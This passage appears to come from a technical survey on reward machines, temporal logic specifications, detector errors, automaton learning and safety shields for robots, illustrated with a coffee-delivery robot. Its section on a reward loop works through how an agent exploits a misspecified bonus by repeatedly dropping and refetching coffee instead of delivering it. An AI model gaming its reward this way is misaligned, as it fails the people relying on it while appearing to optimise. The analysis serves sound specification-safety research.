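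Robots in the real world are harder to judge. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) asked 13 models whether a robot had succeeded in 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best model scored 77 percent on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, where guessing scores 50 percent. The models did well when the answer depended on which object had moved, but none passed 60 percent on assembly tasks, where success depends on whether parts have made contact. They tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear, and more reasoning did not fix this.

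Training a model for one robot can give much better results. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2 percent balanced accuracy for a fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter model on 268 new episodes from one type of robot. That result may not hold for other robots, since the specialised detectors in FailBench did worse than nearly all the general-purpose models.

### Errors that come together

The 63 percent calculation assumed independent errors, but real detectors tend to repeat a mistake for as long as the scene that caused it stays in view. This can help over a long episode, because the same number of wrong labels may come from a few bad scenes. But it defeats any method that treats repeated reports as independent evidence, as the gold-mining robot did. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Murray, 2021) computes the probability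 that a car satisfies a formula from its detector's average error rates, which do not show whether the errors come in runs.

Parac and Ardon trained a small network to imitate Gemma's labels. On the grid, it reached almost 100 percent accuracy because Gemma's errors were random and gave it no pattern to learn. On "window is fully open", where Gemma's errors were systematic, it scored 58.3 percent, slightly below Gemma.

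Adding a second detector helps less than it would if the detectors' errors were independent. If two detectors each raise a false alarm on 1 percent of steps, independent errors would coincide on 0.01 percent of steps. If the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes, they coincide on 0.5 percent, fifty times as often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026), different models' errors on numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty estimates carried only as much information as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591) ≈ 1.65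 independent ones. Both studies tested language models on text, so the figures for cameras may differ.

### Whether better perception helps both sides

If detection errors are independent, cutting the false detection rate by a factor of ten lets an automaton run ten times as long at the same risk. A recurrent policy also gains from clearer perception, but it still makes tracking errors of its own, so progress in perception should help the automaton at least as much. Parac and Ardon's results also suggest this. On a task that required visiting three triangles in order, agents succeeded 100 percent of the time with an automaton that used Gemma's labels for single events, but at most 31 percent of the time when Gemma instead judged progress on the whole task.

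Larger models make better detectors, but the gains are uneven. In FailBench, models from one family with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 53, 65 and 69 percent. The tests did not include the strongest models of 2026. Those may do better, but a video may not show whether a peg has made contact.

No detector, however large, can read a traffic light outside the camera's view. The car could estimate the colour from the time since it last detected a change, but then the detector needs its own memory, and learned memory is the natural candidate. The designer could also add a rule against reversing into the intersection. The car can read its own gear, so that rule depends on an event it can detect almost without error.

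## When the formula or the automaton is wrong

A rule against reversing into the intersection helps only if its author writes it correctly. Even with perfect detectors, an automaton built from the wrong formula implements the wrong rule exactly. A specification error is a formula or automaton whose meaning differs from what its author intended. The coffee task is small enough to show the main kinds of specification error in full.

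### Mistakes in the coffee formula

The correct formula is F(coffee ∧ X F office) ∧ G ¬decoration. Suppose the author leaves out the ordering and writes F coffee ∧ F office for the first part. This also accepts a robot that visits the office first and finishes at the coffee machine. Whether anyone notices the mistake depends on where the robot starts. From cell (4, 6), the coffee machine is one cell to the left and the office is two cells below. Going to the coffee machine first takes four moves and going to the office first takes five, so the trained robot delivers the coffee and the test doesn't reveal the mistake. If the robot starts one cell lower, going to the office first takes four moves and going to the coffee machine first takes five. The robot then learns to visit the office without coffee, walk to the coffee machine and stop.

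A rule can also hold because its trigger never occurs. "Any coffee that the robot picks up must reach the office" becomes G(coffee → F office), and a robot that never picks up coffee satisfies it. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. It is harmless when the formula is only used to monitor the robot, but if the formula is the whole objective, it rewards the robot for staying where it is.

The "until" operator, U, causes a related problem. The formula ¬office U coffee requires the robot to get coffee at some point and to stay out of the office before then. A weaker operator, W, drops the first requirement, so a robot that never gets coffee and never enters the office also satisfies ¬office W coffee. A goal written with W may therefore produce a robot that waits in the corridor forever. If a monitor uses U where the author meant W, it will report a violation every day that nobody wants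 coffee.

Leaving out G ¬decoration lets the robot walk through a vase. A misplaced constraint is easier to overlook, as in F(coffee ∧ X F office ∧ G ¬decoration). Here G ¬decoration is inside the "eventually" operator F, so it applies only once the robot picks up the coffee, and the robot may break decorations on its way to the coffee machine.

### A reward loop

An automaton can have the right states and still give the wrong rewards. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 0.1 for picking up coffee, to speed up learning, and 1 for delivering it, which ends the episode. The designer also adds an arrow from u₁ back to u₀, taken when the gripper is empty, so that a robot that drops its coffee learns to fetch another. Each change is sensible, but together they let the robot collect the pickup bonus repeatedly by dropping the coffee and picking up more.

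Let the office be 10 steps from the coffee machine, and let dropping the coffee and fetching another also take 10 steps. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward 10 steps away keeps 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 of its value. Counted from the first pickup, the two plans are worth:

- Delivering: 0.1 + 0.99¹⁰ × 1 ≈ 1.004
- Looping: 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰ + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 1.046

The robot faces the same choice after every pickup, so a robot that maximizes its reward never delivers the coffee.

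If the loop took 11 steps, it would be worth only 0.955 and the robot would deliver instead. With 10 steps, the robot loops whenever the bonus is above 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 lowers that threshold to about 0.01, so a smaller bonus is enough to make a more far-sighted agent loop. Someone reading the transition table can see that it contains a rewarded cycle, but not whether the robot will use it, because that depends on distances and the discount factor.

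Shaped rewards like those in the Prob-IRM experiments avoid the problem, because the agent then loses 1.02 for dropping the coffee, more than the 0.97 it gains for fetching it.

Learned memory would not help, since a recurrent policy trained on the same rewards has the same incentive. The loop is only about 4 percent better than delivering, so a weak learner might well just learn to deliver. A stronger learner is more likely to find the loop, so more compute can make a specification error more harmful.

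### How often people write the wrong formula

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) report four rounds of surveys over two years. The project began after two of the researchers heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL at a research talk, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed.

In the first round, in spring 2020, 90 students on a university logic course wrote questions for one another, which revealed misunderstandings that experts might not have thought to test. The second round gave 57 students from the next year's course 19 questions about a panel of red, green and blue lights. In the third, 29 researchers with some experience of LTL each answered nine of those questions. Most of them worked at least partly in formal methods, the field that uses logic to check software and hardware. In the fourth, 11 students reasoned aloud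 while answering questions about a robotic locomotive.

In the later rounds, participants judged whether a formula was true of a given sequence, translated a formula into English, or wrote a formula for an English sentence. Writing formulas was the hardest of the three tasks, and it is what people must do when they specify an objective or a monitor.

| Group | Wrong when putting LTL into English | Wrong when putting English into LTL |
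|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Some of the students' errors came from ambiguous English. In 2021, 18 of their formulas fitted a reasonable reading that the researchers had not intended. For example, some students took "Blue will turn on" to mean a change from off to on. Without those answers, that year's error rate would be about 41 percent.

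The next table lists the most common logical errors in written formulas, with the examples adapted to the coffee robot and the traffic light. One answer can count in several rows.

| Error | Example | What the author meant | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always" missing or misplaced | ¬decoration | G ¬decoration | 47 | 7 | 10 |
| Another condition missing | F(coffee ∧ X G ¬coffee) | Fetch coffee exactly once | 30 | 4 | 8 |
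| Wrong or extra temporal operator | (G ¬office) U coffee | ¬office U coffee | 22 | 1 | 2 |
| Condition applied at the wrong step | F(coffee ∧ office) | F(coffee ∧ X F office) | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong connective or event | G(red light ∧ stop) | G(red light → stop) | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| "Eventually" missing | coffee | F coffee | 10 | 0 | 3 |

Without "always" (G), the formula ¬decoration protects the decorations only at the first step. The formula (G ¬office) U coffee bans the robot from the office forever unless it starts at the coffee machine. A robot that fetches ten cups satisfies the formula in the second row, F(coffee ∧ X G ¬coffee), because no more coffee follows the tenth. People who write this seem to read F as "the first time that". All four researchers counted in that row made an error of this type, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

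People misread "until" mainly when translating formulas into English. Half of the 2021 students and 9 of the 11 students in 2022 mistook U for its weaker version. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) discuss another misreading, that the first condition has to stop when the second begins. Someone who reads "carrying U office" this way will expect the robot to have put the cup down when it reaches the office, but a robot that enters still holding the cup also satisfies the formula.

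The 2021 students could check the syntax of their formulas but were asked not to check the meaning with software, so they might do better at work, where they could use it. A 2024 follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, suggests that expertise alone does not prevent errors. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed people at a symposium on temporal logic over finite sequences, along with a few others who may have been the attendees' colleagues. These specialists got 34 percent of their formulas wrong. Two classes of students who had just studied the subject got 21 and 25 percent wrong, perhaps because they did the survey as homework while the specialists had a 15-minute slot at the symposium. Novices on an embedded systems course got 66 percent wrong after reading a textbook, and 63 percent wrong on a harder set of questions after a lecture. The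 "exactly once" error appeared again, made by 14 people across the groups.

The same researchers have turned their list of errors into a free online tutor, described in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025). By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 multiple-choice questions and got 23 percent of them wrong. Their three most common errors matched the top three in the table above, in the same order. The tutor's design partly produces this agreement, because it creates wrong options from the list and gives learners more practice on errors they have already made. The figures do not show whether the practice makes anyone better at writing formulas.

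### Whether people can spot a bad specification

Someone inspecting a formula that another person wrote or a program learned has to decide whether it rules out everything it should. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL with numerical thresholds and time limits, so a formula can require a robot to reach a flag within 30 steps.

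The 62 participants included 13 who rated themselves familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case had a map and a specification for the blue team's robots, written as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win and, if not, whether no plan could satisfy it or some plan could satisfy it and still lose.

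Participants averaged 45 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33 percent. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. Neither the format nor the length of the specification made a significant difference, although participants preferred the English text.

Participants also leaned towards approval. More often than not, they approved both sound specifications and ones that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. On the coffee task, such a person would try F coffee ∧ F office on a walk that visits the coffee machine first, see a delivery and approve the formula. Participants who knew formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

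Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic makes systems interpretable. None of them had tested the claim on people. Siu and colleagues conclude that temporal logic specifications are not inherently readable enough for people to check a system with them, but leave open the possibility that better presentation and training could help.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether drawing example walks helps people judge specifications. In a similar game with 55 participants, two groups had to draw walks before they answered. To approve a specification, they drew three walks that satisfied it and won the game. To reject one, they drew a walk that satisfied it but lost. One of these groups also had software that screened out any walk that broke the specification.

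| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draws walks, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draws walks, automatic feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and guessing would score 50 percent because there were only two answers. Without feedback, about a third of the walks broke the specification they were meant to illustrate. Three winning walks also do not prove that no losing walk exists. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot *wanted* to be caught and then checking whether the specification would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could look for such edge cases and show them to the inspector.

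These results weaken the claim that people can audit an automaton by reading it. But the specifications were long, with 17 to 49 symbols in the first study and 43 to 97 in the second, whereas the coffee formula has about ten. Many participants had never seen temporal logic, and none could use a program to find counterexamples. Neither study used transition tables. A six-row table may well be easier to check than a formula, but that also needs to be tested on people.

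### Language models as translators

An author can also describe the task in English and have a language model write the formula. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They generated 897 random formulas, used fixed rules to turn each into stiff English, and had three language models paraphrase the results. Other models then translated the sentences back into LTL, and a program checked whether each answer was logically equivalent to the original formula.

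| Model | Correct with instructions only | Correct with a few examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 59% |
| Mistral Medium | 51% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 47% |

Accuracy fell as the formulas grew larger and nested more temporal operators. Newer models probably do better, and these scores may understate accuracy on everyday requirements, since few people want rules as large as these, with up to ten events and 80 operators and propositions. The English paraphrases also caused some of the errors. Bayat and colleagues hand-checked the paraphrases that every model had got wrong. They rewrote 29 percent of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by 9 to 11 points. On an older benchmark with only 43 formula templates, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 76 percent and GPT-5.5 reached 74, although previous work had reported 95 to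 100 percent on it.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. They conclude that language models are becoming useful assistants for this work, with a person still involved. One of their measures counts a requirement as solved if any of several attempts is correct. By that measure, a model that is right 68 percent of the time would succeed 99.7 percent of the time with five independent attempts. But someone then has to pick a correct formula out of the five, which is similar to the task that people did badly in the validation studies.

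A well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) constrains small models to valid LTL syntax and shows them relevant examples. With Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of well-formed formulas from 10 to 93 percent, but only 39 percent had the right meaning, so a parser would miss most of the errors.

Like people, the models go wrong on ambiguous sentences, and changing the format does not help either group much. Alamdari and colleagues gave language models seven kinds of temporal rule in loose English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula attached. No version reliably made the models better at judging whether a sequence obeyed the rule, just as the English text did not help participants in the capture-the-flag study. It is less clear whether models also drop "always" or read F as "the first time that". Scoring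 formulas only as right or wrong would not reveal this, but researchers could sort the wrong ones by the error types Greenman and colleagues developed for people.

### Ways to catch the errors

The most promising checks let the author judge example behavior without reading a formula. Suppose two candidates for the coffee task are F coffee ∧ F office and F(coffee ∧ X F office). A program can search for a short sequence that satisfies only one of them, such as {office}, {coffee}. It then asks the author whether a robot that goes to the office and then to the coffee machine has done the job. If the author answers no, the program discards the first formula.

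Roy and Huang (2026) build a complete method on this idea in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. Their program lists every formula up to a certain size, sometimes as many as 5.1 million. It keeps those that fit the author's answers so far and asks about sequences on which the remaining formulas give different results. The author can also give hints in English, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup". In tests on 36 target formulas, the program found every one when it compared all the remaining candidates. After ten initial examples, it needed 6.2 more questions on average, or 2.5 when it asked only about sequences that could happen in a given environment. One target formula, which required a delivery after each pickup and before the next, took 16 answers to find with a hint and 20 without.

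In these tests, a program stood in for the author and always answered correctly. A person would sometimes answer wrongly, and a wrong answer would permanently remove the correct formula, because each answer removes every formula that disagrees with it. If a person gets 2 percent of the answers wrong, the chance that all 16 are right is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72 percent. The method would need a way to ask questions again, and it would need to be tested with people.

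Some evidence from practice suggests that examples help people write formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translated dangerous driving scenarios into STL with the help of STL Debugger, which generates example behaviour from a draft formula. Its developers found the tool useful even though they had backgrounds in logic, but this is a report of their own experience, not a controlled comparison.

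Bayat and colleagues' system translates each formula back into English and asks the user to confirm it. This could catch gross errors, but F coffee ∧ F office would become something like "eventually coffee holds and eventually office holds", which a hurried user might well accept. In the capture-the-flag results, English text was no easier to judge than symbols, which is a reason not to rely on this check alone.

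Other checks each suit a particular error:

- A vacuity check tests whether part of a formula makes any difference. If a robot satisfies G(coffee → F office), the check replaces "F office" with *false*. If the robot still satisfies the formula, it never picked up any coffee.
- A simulation shows a reward loop almost immediately, because the robot keeps dropping its coffee. It can miss the lost ordering if every run starts from cell (4, 6), so the designer should vary the starting cell.
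- A model checker searches for behaviour of the system that violates the formula. As Greenman and colleagues warn, it finds nothing if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way. A robot trained on F coffee ∧ F office will pass a check against that formula.
- Specification patterns are ready-made formulas for common requirements, such as visiting places in a fixed order. They spare the author from combining F and X by hand, but the author still has to see that the order matters and choose the right pattern.

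Designers of specification languages can prevent some errors. In Electrum, the language students used in the 2021 study, "after" meant "in the next state" and a space between two terms meant "and". Some students wrote "red after (not red)" as they would in English, and the software accepted it but gave it a meaning they had not intended. After the study, the group that maintains the related language Alloy agreed to treat such formulas as syntax errors.

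None of the checks on formulas can reveal an event that is missing from the vocabulary. If the only propositions are "coffee", "office" and "decoration", no question about a sequence of events can involve the laptop on the desk. Watching the simulated robot might reveal the omission, but only if the simulated office has laptops.

### The same mistakes without an automaton

An agent trained end to end also needs a reward, demonstrations or instructions, and any of these can be wrong. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher whom Hurley and colleagues cite, observed that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than from errors in implementing them. Her observation applies however the system represents its requirements.

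Demonstrations can also fail to show that the order matters. Suppose a person shows a robot how to fetch coffee, and every demonstration starts at cell (4, 6), where it is natural to visit the coffee machine first. The recordings fit "visit both places" just as well as "visit the coffee machine and then the office". A network trained on them will generalize one way or the other, and nobody will know which until the robot starts somewhere else. If both readings are written as formulas, a program can compare them and produce a sequence that satisfies one but not the other.

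A network that computes the reward can contain any of the errors in this section, but it has no clause or arrow where the error can be located. Testing it on recorded walks only samples its behaviour, whereas a computer can compare two versions of the coffee automaton and either prove that they agree or find a difference. People are poor at finding errors by reading, so this automatic check is a better argument for automata than readability.

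Learned objectives can capture constraints that nobody thinks to write down. A person demonstrating the task will walk around a laptop without mentioning it, and a large pretrained model may infer from "bring me a coffee" that it should not knock things over. A designer can therefore check a written automaton by scoring the same recorded walks with it and with a learned reward, then having a person look at walks where the scores disagree. For example, a walk that knocks over the laptop may get full marks from the automaton but a poor score from the learned reward.

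## Getting an automaton from a learned system

Recorded walks can expose errors in an automaton, and with enough of them a program can build one. The result is still an exact table with finitely many states, but nobody has to write it by hand. A program can infer the table from an agent's experience, gradient descent can train it along with the policy, or an algorithm can extract it from a network after training. More recently, language models have written reward machines from English descriptions.

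### Inferring a machine from experience

Prob-IRM and the reward machines that Toro Icarte and colleagues learned in 2019 both relied on events that people had chosen. The LSRM algorithm of Krug and Neider can work without them. It reads raw coordinates, and each transition has a condition such as "x is at least 2 and below 3", whose numbers the algorithm must find. It works in a loop:

1. Start with a machine that has a single state.
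2. Train the agent with the machine's state as an extra input, and compare the rewards the machine predicts with the real ones.
3. When they differ, save the episode as a counterexample.
4. Use a constraint solver to look for a one-state machine that reproduces every reward in the saved episodes. If there is none, try two states, then three, and so on.
5. Restart the agent's training with the new machine.

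In the coffee task, suppose the first machine always predicts a reward of 0. The walk left, right, down, down earns 1, which contradicts it. A one-state machine can still explain this walk if it predicts 1 in the office. Then the agent walks down, down and earns 0, so the machine needs a second state to record something that happened only on the first walk. That could be the visit to the coffee machine or the return to the starting cell. A machine that predicts 1 when the agent returns to the start and then reaches the office fits both walks, but it is ruled out when the agent walks right, left, down, down and earns 0.

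Krug and Neider prove that the learned machine eventually predicts every reward the agent can encounter if the conditions are expressive enough and every sequence of states keeps recurring. They tested the algorithm on an office grid where the agent visits two rooms in order and returns to its starting point. The learned machine was correct but had one state fewer than the original, because the episode ends with the last reward and no state is needed after it. With continuous coordinates, the learned boundaries were slightly off, but the agent still learned a good policy. For example, one side of a room ran from about 4.99995 to 6.0005 instead of 5 to 6.

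Dropping a state was harmless there, but it could remove a safety rule from the coffee task. Breaking a decoration ends the episode with a reward of 0, so a machine without the "reject" state predicts every reward correctly. The learned table would then contain no ban on breaking decorations. A penalty for breaking them would restore the ban, at least for the decorations that the agent broke in training.

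In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) learn a reward machine without observing rewards or events. They assume access to an expert's policy, including the probability of each action after any history. If two histories end in the same cell but the expert acts differently after each, the machine must be in a different state after each. Each such pair gives a constraint, and a solver looks for combinations of machine and labelling function that satisfy all the constraints.

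On a 4 × 4 grid where a robot patrols four rooms, histories of up to nine steps produced 414 million of these pairs. A more efficient version picks the histories on which the remaining candidate machines split most evenly, so that one answer can eliminate about half of them. It needed 292,000 pairs and half the computing time, and found the right machine in 29 of 30 trials, counting as right any of 36 solutions that differ only in how they name the states and symbols. The output might show that certain cells share symbol 2, but a person would have to work out that symbol 2 is room B.

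Inference can also be much faster than in the Prob-IRM experiments. Wu and colleagues, who infer a separate automaton for facts such as whether the agent has the key, report speedups of up to three orders of magnitude over earlier methods. Their algorithm builds on a technique that starts with a separate state for each recorded history and merges states as long as no recording contradicts the merge. However, the algorithm assumes a deterministic environment and a correct labelling function.

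### Training the automaton with the network

Gradient descent cannot adjust a transition that either happens or doesn't, so the Neural Reward Machines of Umili and colleagues replace definite transitions with probabilities. Their training method started from a known automaton. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, train the automaton as well:

pₜ = softmax(g(sₜ)/τ),  qₜ = Σⱼ pₜ[j] · qₜ₋₁Tⱼ,  r̂ₜ = qₜR

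The network g scores the possible symbols for the raw state sₜ, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities pₜ. The vector qₜ holds the probability of each machine state, Tⱼ is the table of transition probabilities for symbol j, and R gives the probability of each reward value in each state. Lowering the temperature τ pushes the probabilities toward 0 or 1, so the model behaves almost like an ordinary automaton. For example, scores of 2 and 1 become 73 and 27 percent at τ = 1, but 99.995 and 0.005 percent at τ = 0.1.

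During training, the agent acts with qₜ as an extra input to its policy and records its episodes. At regular intervals, gradient descent adjusts g, T and R so that the predicted rewards match the recorded ones.

If the transitions are deterministic, the equation for qₜ is the same as the one for independent belief updating, so a neural reward machine can make the same mistake as the gold-mining robot that dug repeatedly in one place. Lowering the temperature makes the detector's output nearly all-or-nothing, which brings back the Naive method's weakness instead.

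Dewidar and Umili's agents generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, especially on tasks with something to avoid, where a violation brings an immediate penalty. They gave the model the true number of symbols, five, but using 5 or 30 machine states made little difference. That flexibility is convenient for training, but larger machines are harder to audit, since 30 states and five symbols make 150 transitions to read. The reward curves do not show whether the learned machines match the true ones.

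A designer can also write the automaton and train only the detector. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) fills the tables with ones and zeros from a known automaton and freezes them. With frequent rewards for progress, the agents did almost as well as agents given the correct labelling function. The detector learned much less when rewards came only for completion or failure. For example, if an agent has to visit a pickaxe, a door and a lava cell in any order, a reward at the end shows only that the last cell was one of the three.

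More data cannot always rule out reasoning shortcuts, such as a detector that swaps two events, because the automaton allows some of them. *Neural Reward Machines* includes an algorithm that lists those shortcuts, so a designer can check for them before training.

### Extracting an automaton from a trained network

Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav extracted automata from trained networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018). They used L*, a 1987 algorithm by Dana Angluin that learns an automaton from a teacher's answers, with the network as the teacher. For a network that judges sequences of events in the coffee task, it would work as follows:

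1. Run the network on short sequences and record which ones it accepts.
2. Assign two sequences to the same state unless some continuation separates them. "Office" separates the empty sequence from "coffee", because adding it leads to acceptance only after "coffee".
3. Build an automaton from these states and search for a sequence on which it disagrees with the network.
4. If the search finds one, add it to the record and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

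The search in step 3 is hard because there are infinitely many sequences. Weiss and colleagues group the network's hidden vectors into regions, which gives a second, rougher automaton to compare with the first. When the two give different results for a sequence, running the network on it shows which automaton is wrong, and the algorithm corrects that one.

The search can reveal errors that ordinary testing misses. One network classified its whole test set of simple email addresses correctly, but the search soon found that it misjudged strings such as "25.net". If an extracted automaton and its network agree on 10,000 random sequences, they probably disagree on fewer than 0.03 percent of sequences drawn the same way, but the rate could be much higher on others.

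An extracted automaton can also be more accurate than its network. Many of the networks in the state-tracking experiments made errors on sequences longer than those they were trained on, but an automaton extracted from their behaviour on short sequences could be correct at every length. Deploying the automaton would then be an improvement. If a company deploys the network instead, an auditor who examines the automaton would miss the network's errors on longer sequences.

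Anurag Koul, Sam Greydanus and Alan Fern applied extraction to game-playing policies in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2019). They forced the network's memory and observations through a layer with only a few possible values, recorded the transitions between the resulting codes, and merged equivalent states. Their machine for the video game Pong had three memory states and ten observation symbols. Its transition table is small enough to read easily, but each symbol stands for many different screens. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh and colleagues, 2021) points out that merging can combine states with different meanings, which hides how the policy makes decisions.

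Adriaensen and Maene extended L* to transformers in *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers* (2024). They found that a transformer sometimes misread the symbols that determine its state because its attention had saturated. In such cases, no small automaton describes both the network's usual behavior and its failures.

### Language models that write reward machines

RM-VLM, by Parac, Ardon and colleagues, uses Gemma 4 both to write the reward machine and to label the images. Its inputs are a task in English, a description of the scene and a list of physical constraints (for example, a drawer must be unlocked before it can open). The model first generates propositions that all tasks in an environment can share. It then divides each task into independent parts and writes a small reward machine for each part, and software combines these machines.

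The test covered 12 tasks, with ten runs each. A generated machine counted as correct if it accepted the same shortest sequences, up to 15 steps long, as a machine written by an expert. Given the expert's propositions, the model was correct in all 120 runs. When it wrote a single machine for the whole task instead, it was correct in 87 runs and failed every time on three robot-arm tasks that can be done in several orders. When it also had to invent the propositions, it was correct in 114 runs. The other six machines were malformed, for example because two transitions could apply at once. A program can detect that kind of error without a correct machine to compare against.

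The agents trained on the expert's machines with Gemma's labels, not on these generated machines, so the two results in each row of the table come from separate tests. The last column gives the best result from three methods without a reward machine: imitating the recorded behaviour, having Gemma judge progress on the whole task, and having Gemma judge success on it. In the grid and the 3D room, the agents trained with these three methods had a recurrent network as memory.

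| Task | Correct machines, with invented propositions | Agent's success with RM-VLM | Best success without a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: visit all six objects, red before blue before green | 10 of 10 | 98% | 0% |
| Grid: visit red, blue, then green, avoiding triangles | 10 of 10 | 95% | 15% |
| Robot arm: put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 10 of 10 | 73% | 2% |
| 3D room: pick up all six objects, red before blue before green | 7 of 10 | 74% | 25% |
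| 3D room: pick up red, blue, then green balls, never a box | 10 of 10 | 56% | 18% |
| 3D room: pick up a ball, a box, then another ball | 9 of 10 | 93% | 44% |

In the 3D room, perfect labels raised success on the task with three balls only from 56 to 58 percent, so the main obstacle there was learning the policy.

The prompts also contain much human knowledge. They include about a page of advice on designing reward machines, and some of the "physical constraints" are design rules. For the 3D room, one requires the model to reject every out-of-turn pickup when a task specifies a strict order. Someone who asks for a red box, then a green one, then a blue one might not mind if the robot picked up a ball on the way. Matching the expert's machine shows that the model followed this convention, but not that users would want it. In the grid and the 3D room, the training data also came from agents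 that mostly followed the expert's machines.

### Checking a machine that nobody wrote

Sutton objects to people building their own discoveries into an agent. His objection no longer applies if a general model learns on its own that "has coffee" is worth remembering and writes a small program to record it. More compute should produce better programs, and running them is still exact. The scaling argument, as a prediction about memory, is then compatible with the case for automata. Mistakes in such a memory mostly reduce performance, which ordinary testing can measure.

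Objectives are harder to obtain. LSRM and the neural reward machines learn from rewards, so someone must already have defined what counts as success. They can make an existing reward easier to inspect. For example, a machine learned from the faulty coffee reward would show the rewarded cycle of dropping the cup and fetching another, but it would encode the same fault. Similarly, an extracted automaton that reproduces a policy's behaviour will also reproduce its mistakes, which makes it a poor monitor for that policy.

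A language model can write a new objective, and it gives the symbols English names. These are easier to read than "symbol 2", but they can give false confidence. Gemma often labelled "window is fully open" wrongly, even though the name sounds clear, and a reader who checked only the transition table would not notice the errors.

The RM-VLM tests used an expert's machine as the reference, but a user who relies on a model to write the machine has no such reference. The user could have two models write machines for the same request, find a sequence on which the machines differ, and decide which is right, as with candidate formulas. This misses errors that the models share, and both may well misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

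A generated machine may also leave out the laptop on the desk. RM-VLM, for example, prompts the model to include only propositions that are necessary for the tasks. A designer could instead ask the model to include everything a reasonable person would want the robot to avoid. The machine would then be larger, require more detectors, and no longer match an expert's machine that leaves those things out.

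## Shields and runtime monitors

Unlike the coffee task's reward machine, a monitor meant to protect a vase has to act before the robot breaks it. A shield does this by blocking any action that would make it impossible to guarantee compliance with a formal safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield before the agent starts to learn.

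### From a rule to a set of permitted actions

The method has five steps:

1. Write the safety rule as an automaton that reads what the agent observes and does. Some of its states are unsafe. The rule has to be one that a finite stretch of events can break, such as G ¬decoration.
2. Describe the environment with a second automaton, the abstraction. It can be coarse, but it must allow everything the real environment can do.
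3. Combine the two automata into a game. At each step, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the safety automaton ever enters an unsafe state.
4. Find the winning region, the set of game states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. A program starts with all the safe states and removes any state in which every action might lead out of the set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.
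5. In each state of the winning region, permit exactly those actions that are certain to keep the game inside the region.

The agent always has a permitted action, because every state in the winning region has at least one. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then force a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards.

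A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or it can wait for the agent to choose and replace any unsafe choice. Replacing choices works even with a policy that is already trained and takes no account of the shield. The safety proofs for both kinds of shield hold however the agent chooses, so its policy can use any kind of memory. In one experiment, a deep Q-network played the submarine game Seaquest from screen images. The shield made it surface before its oxygen ran out, and its scores stayed about the same.

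### A tank with a slow valve

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre water tank, but a smaller tank is easier to work through by hand. Its level is a whole number that must stay between 1 and 9. An open valve adds 1 or 2 per step, a closed valve removes 0 or 1, and each choice to open or close the valve lasts three steps. Opening the valve therefore adds 3 to 6 in total, and closing it removes 0 to 3.

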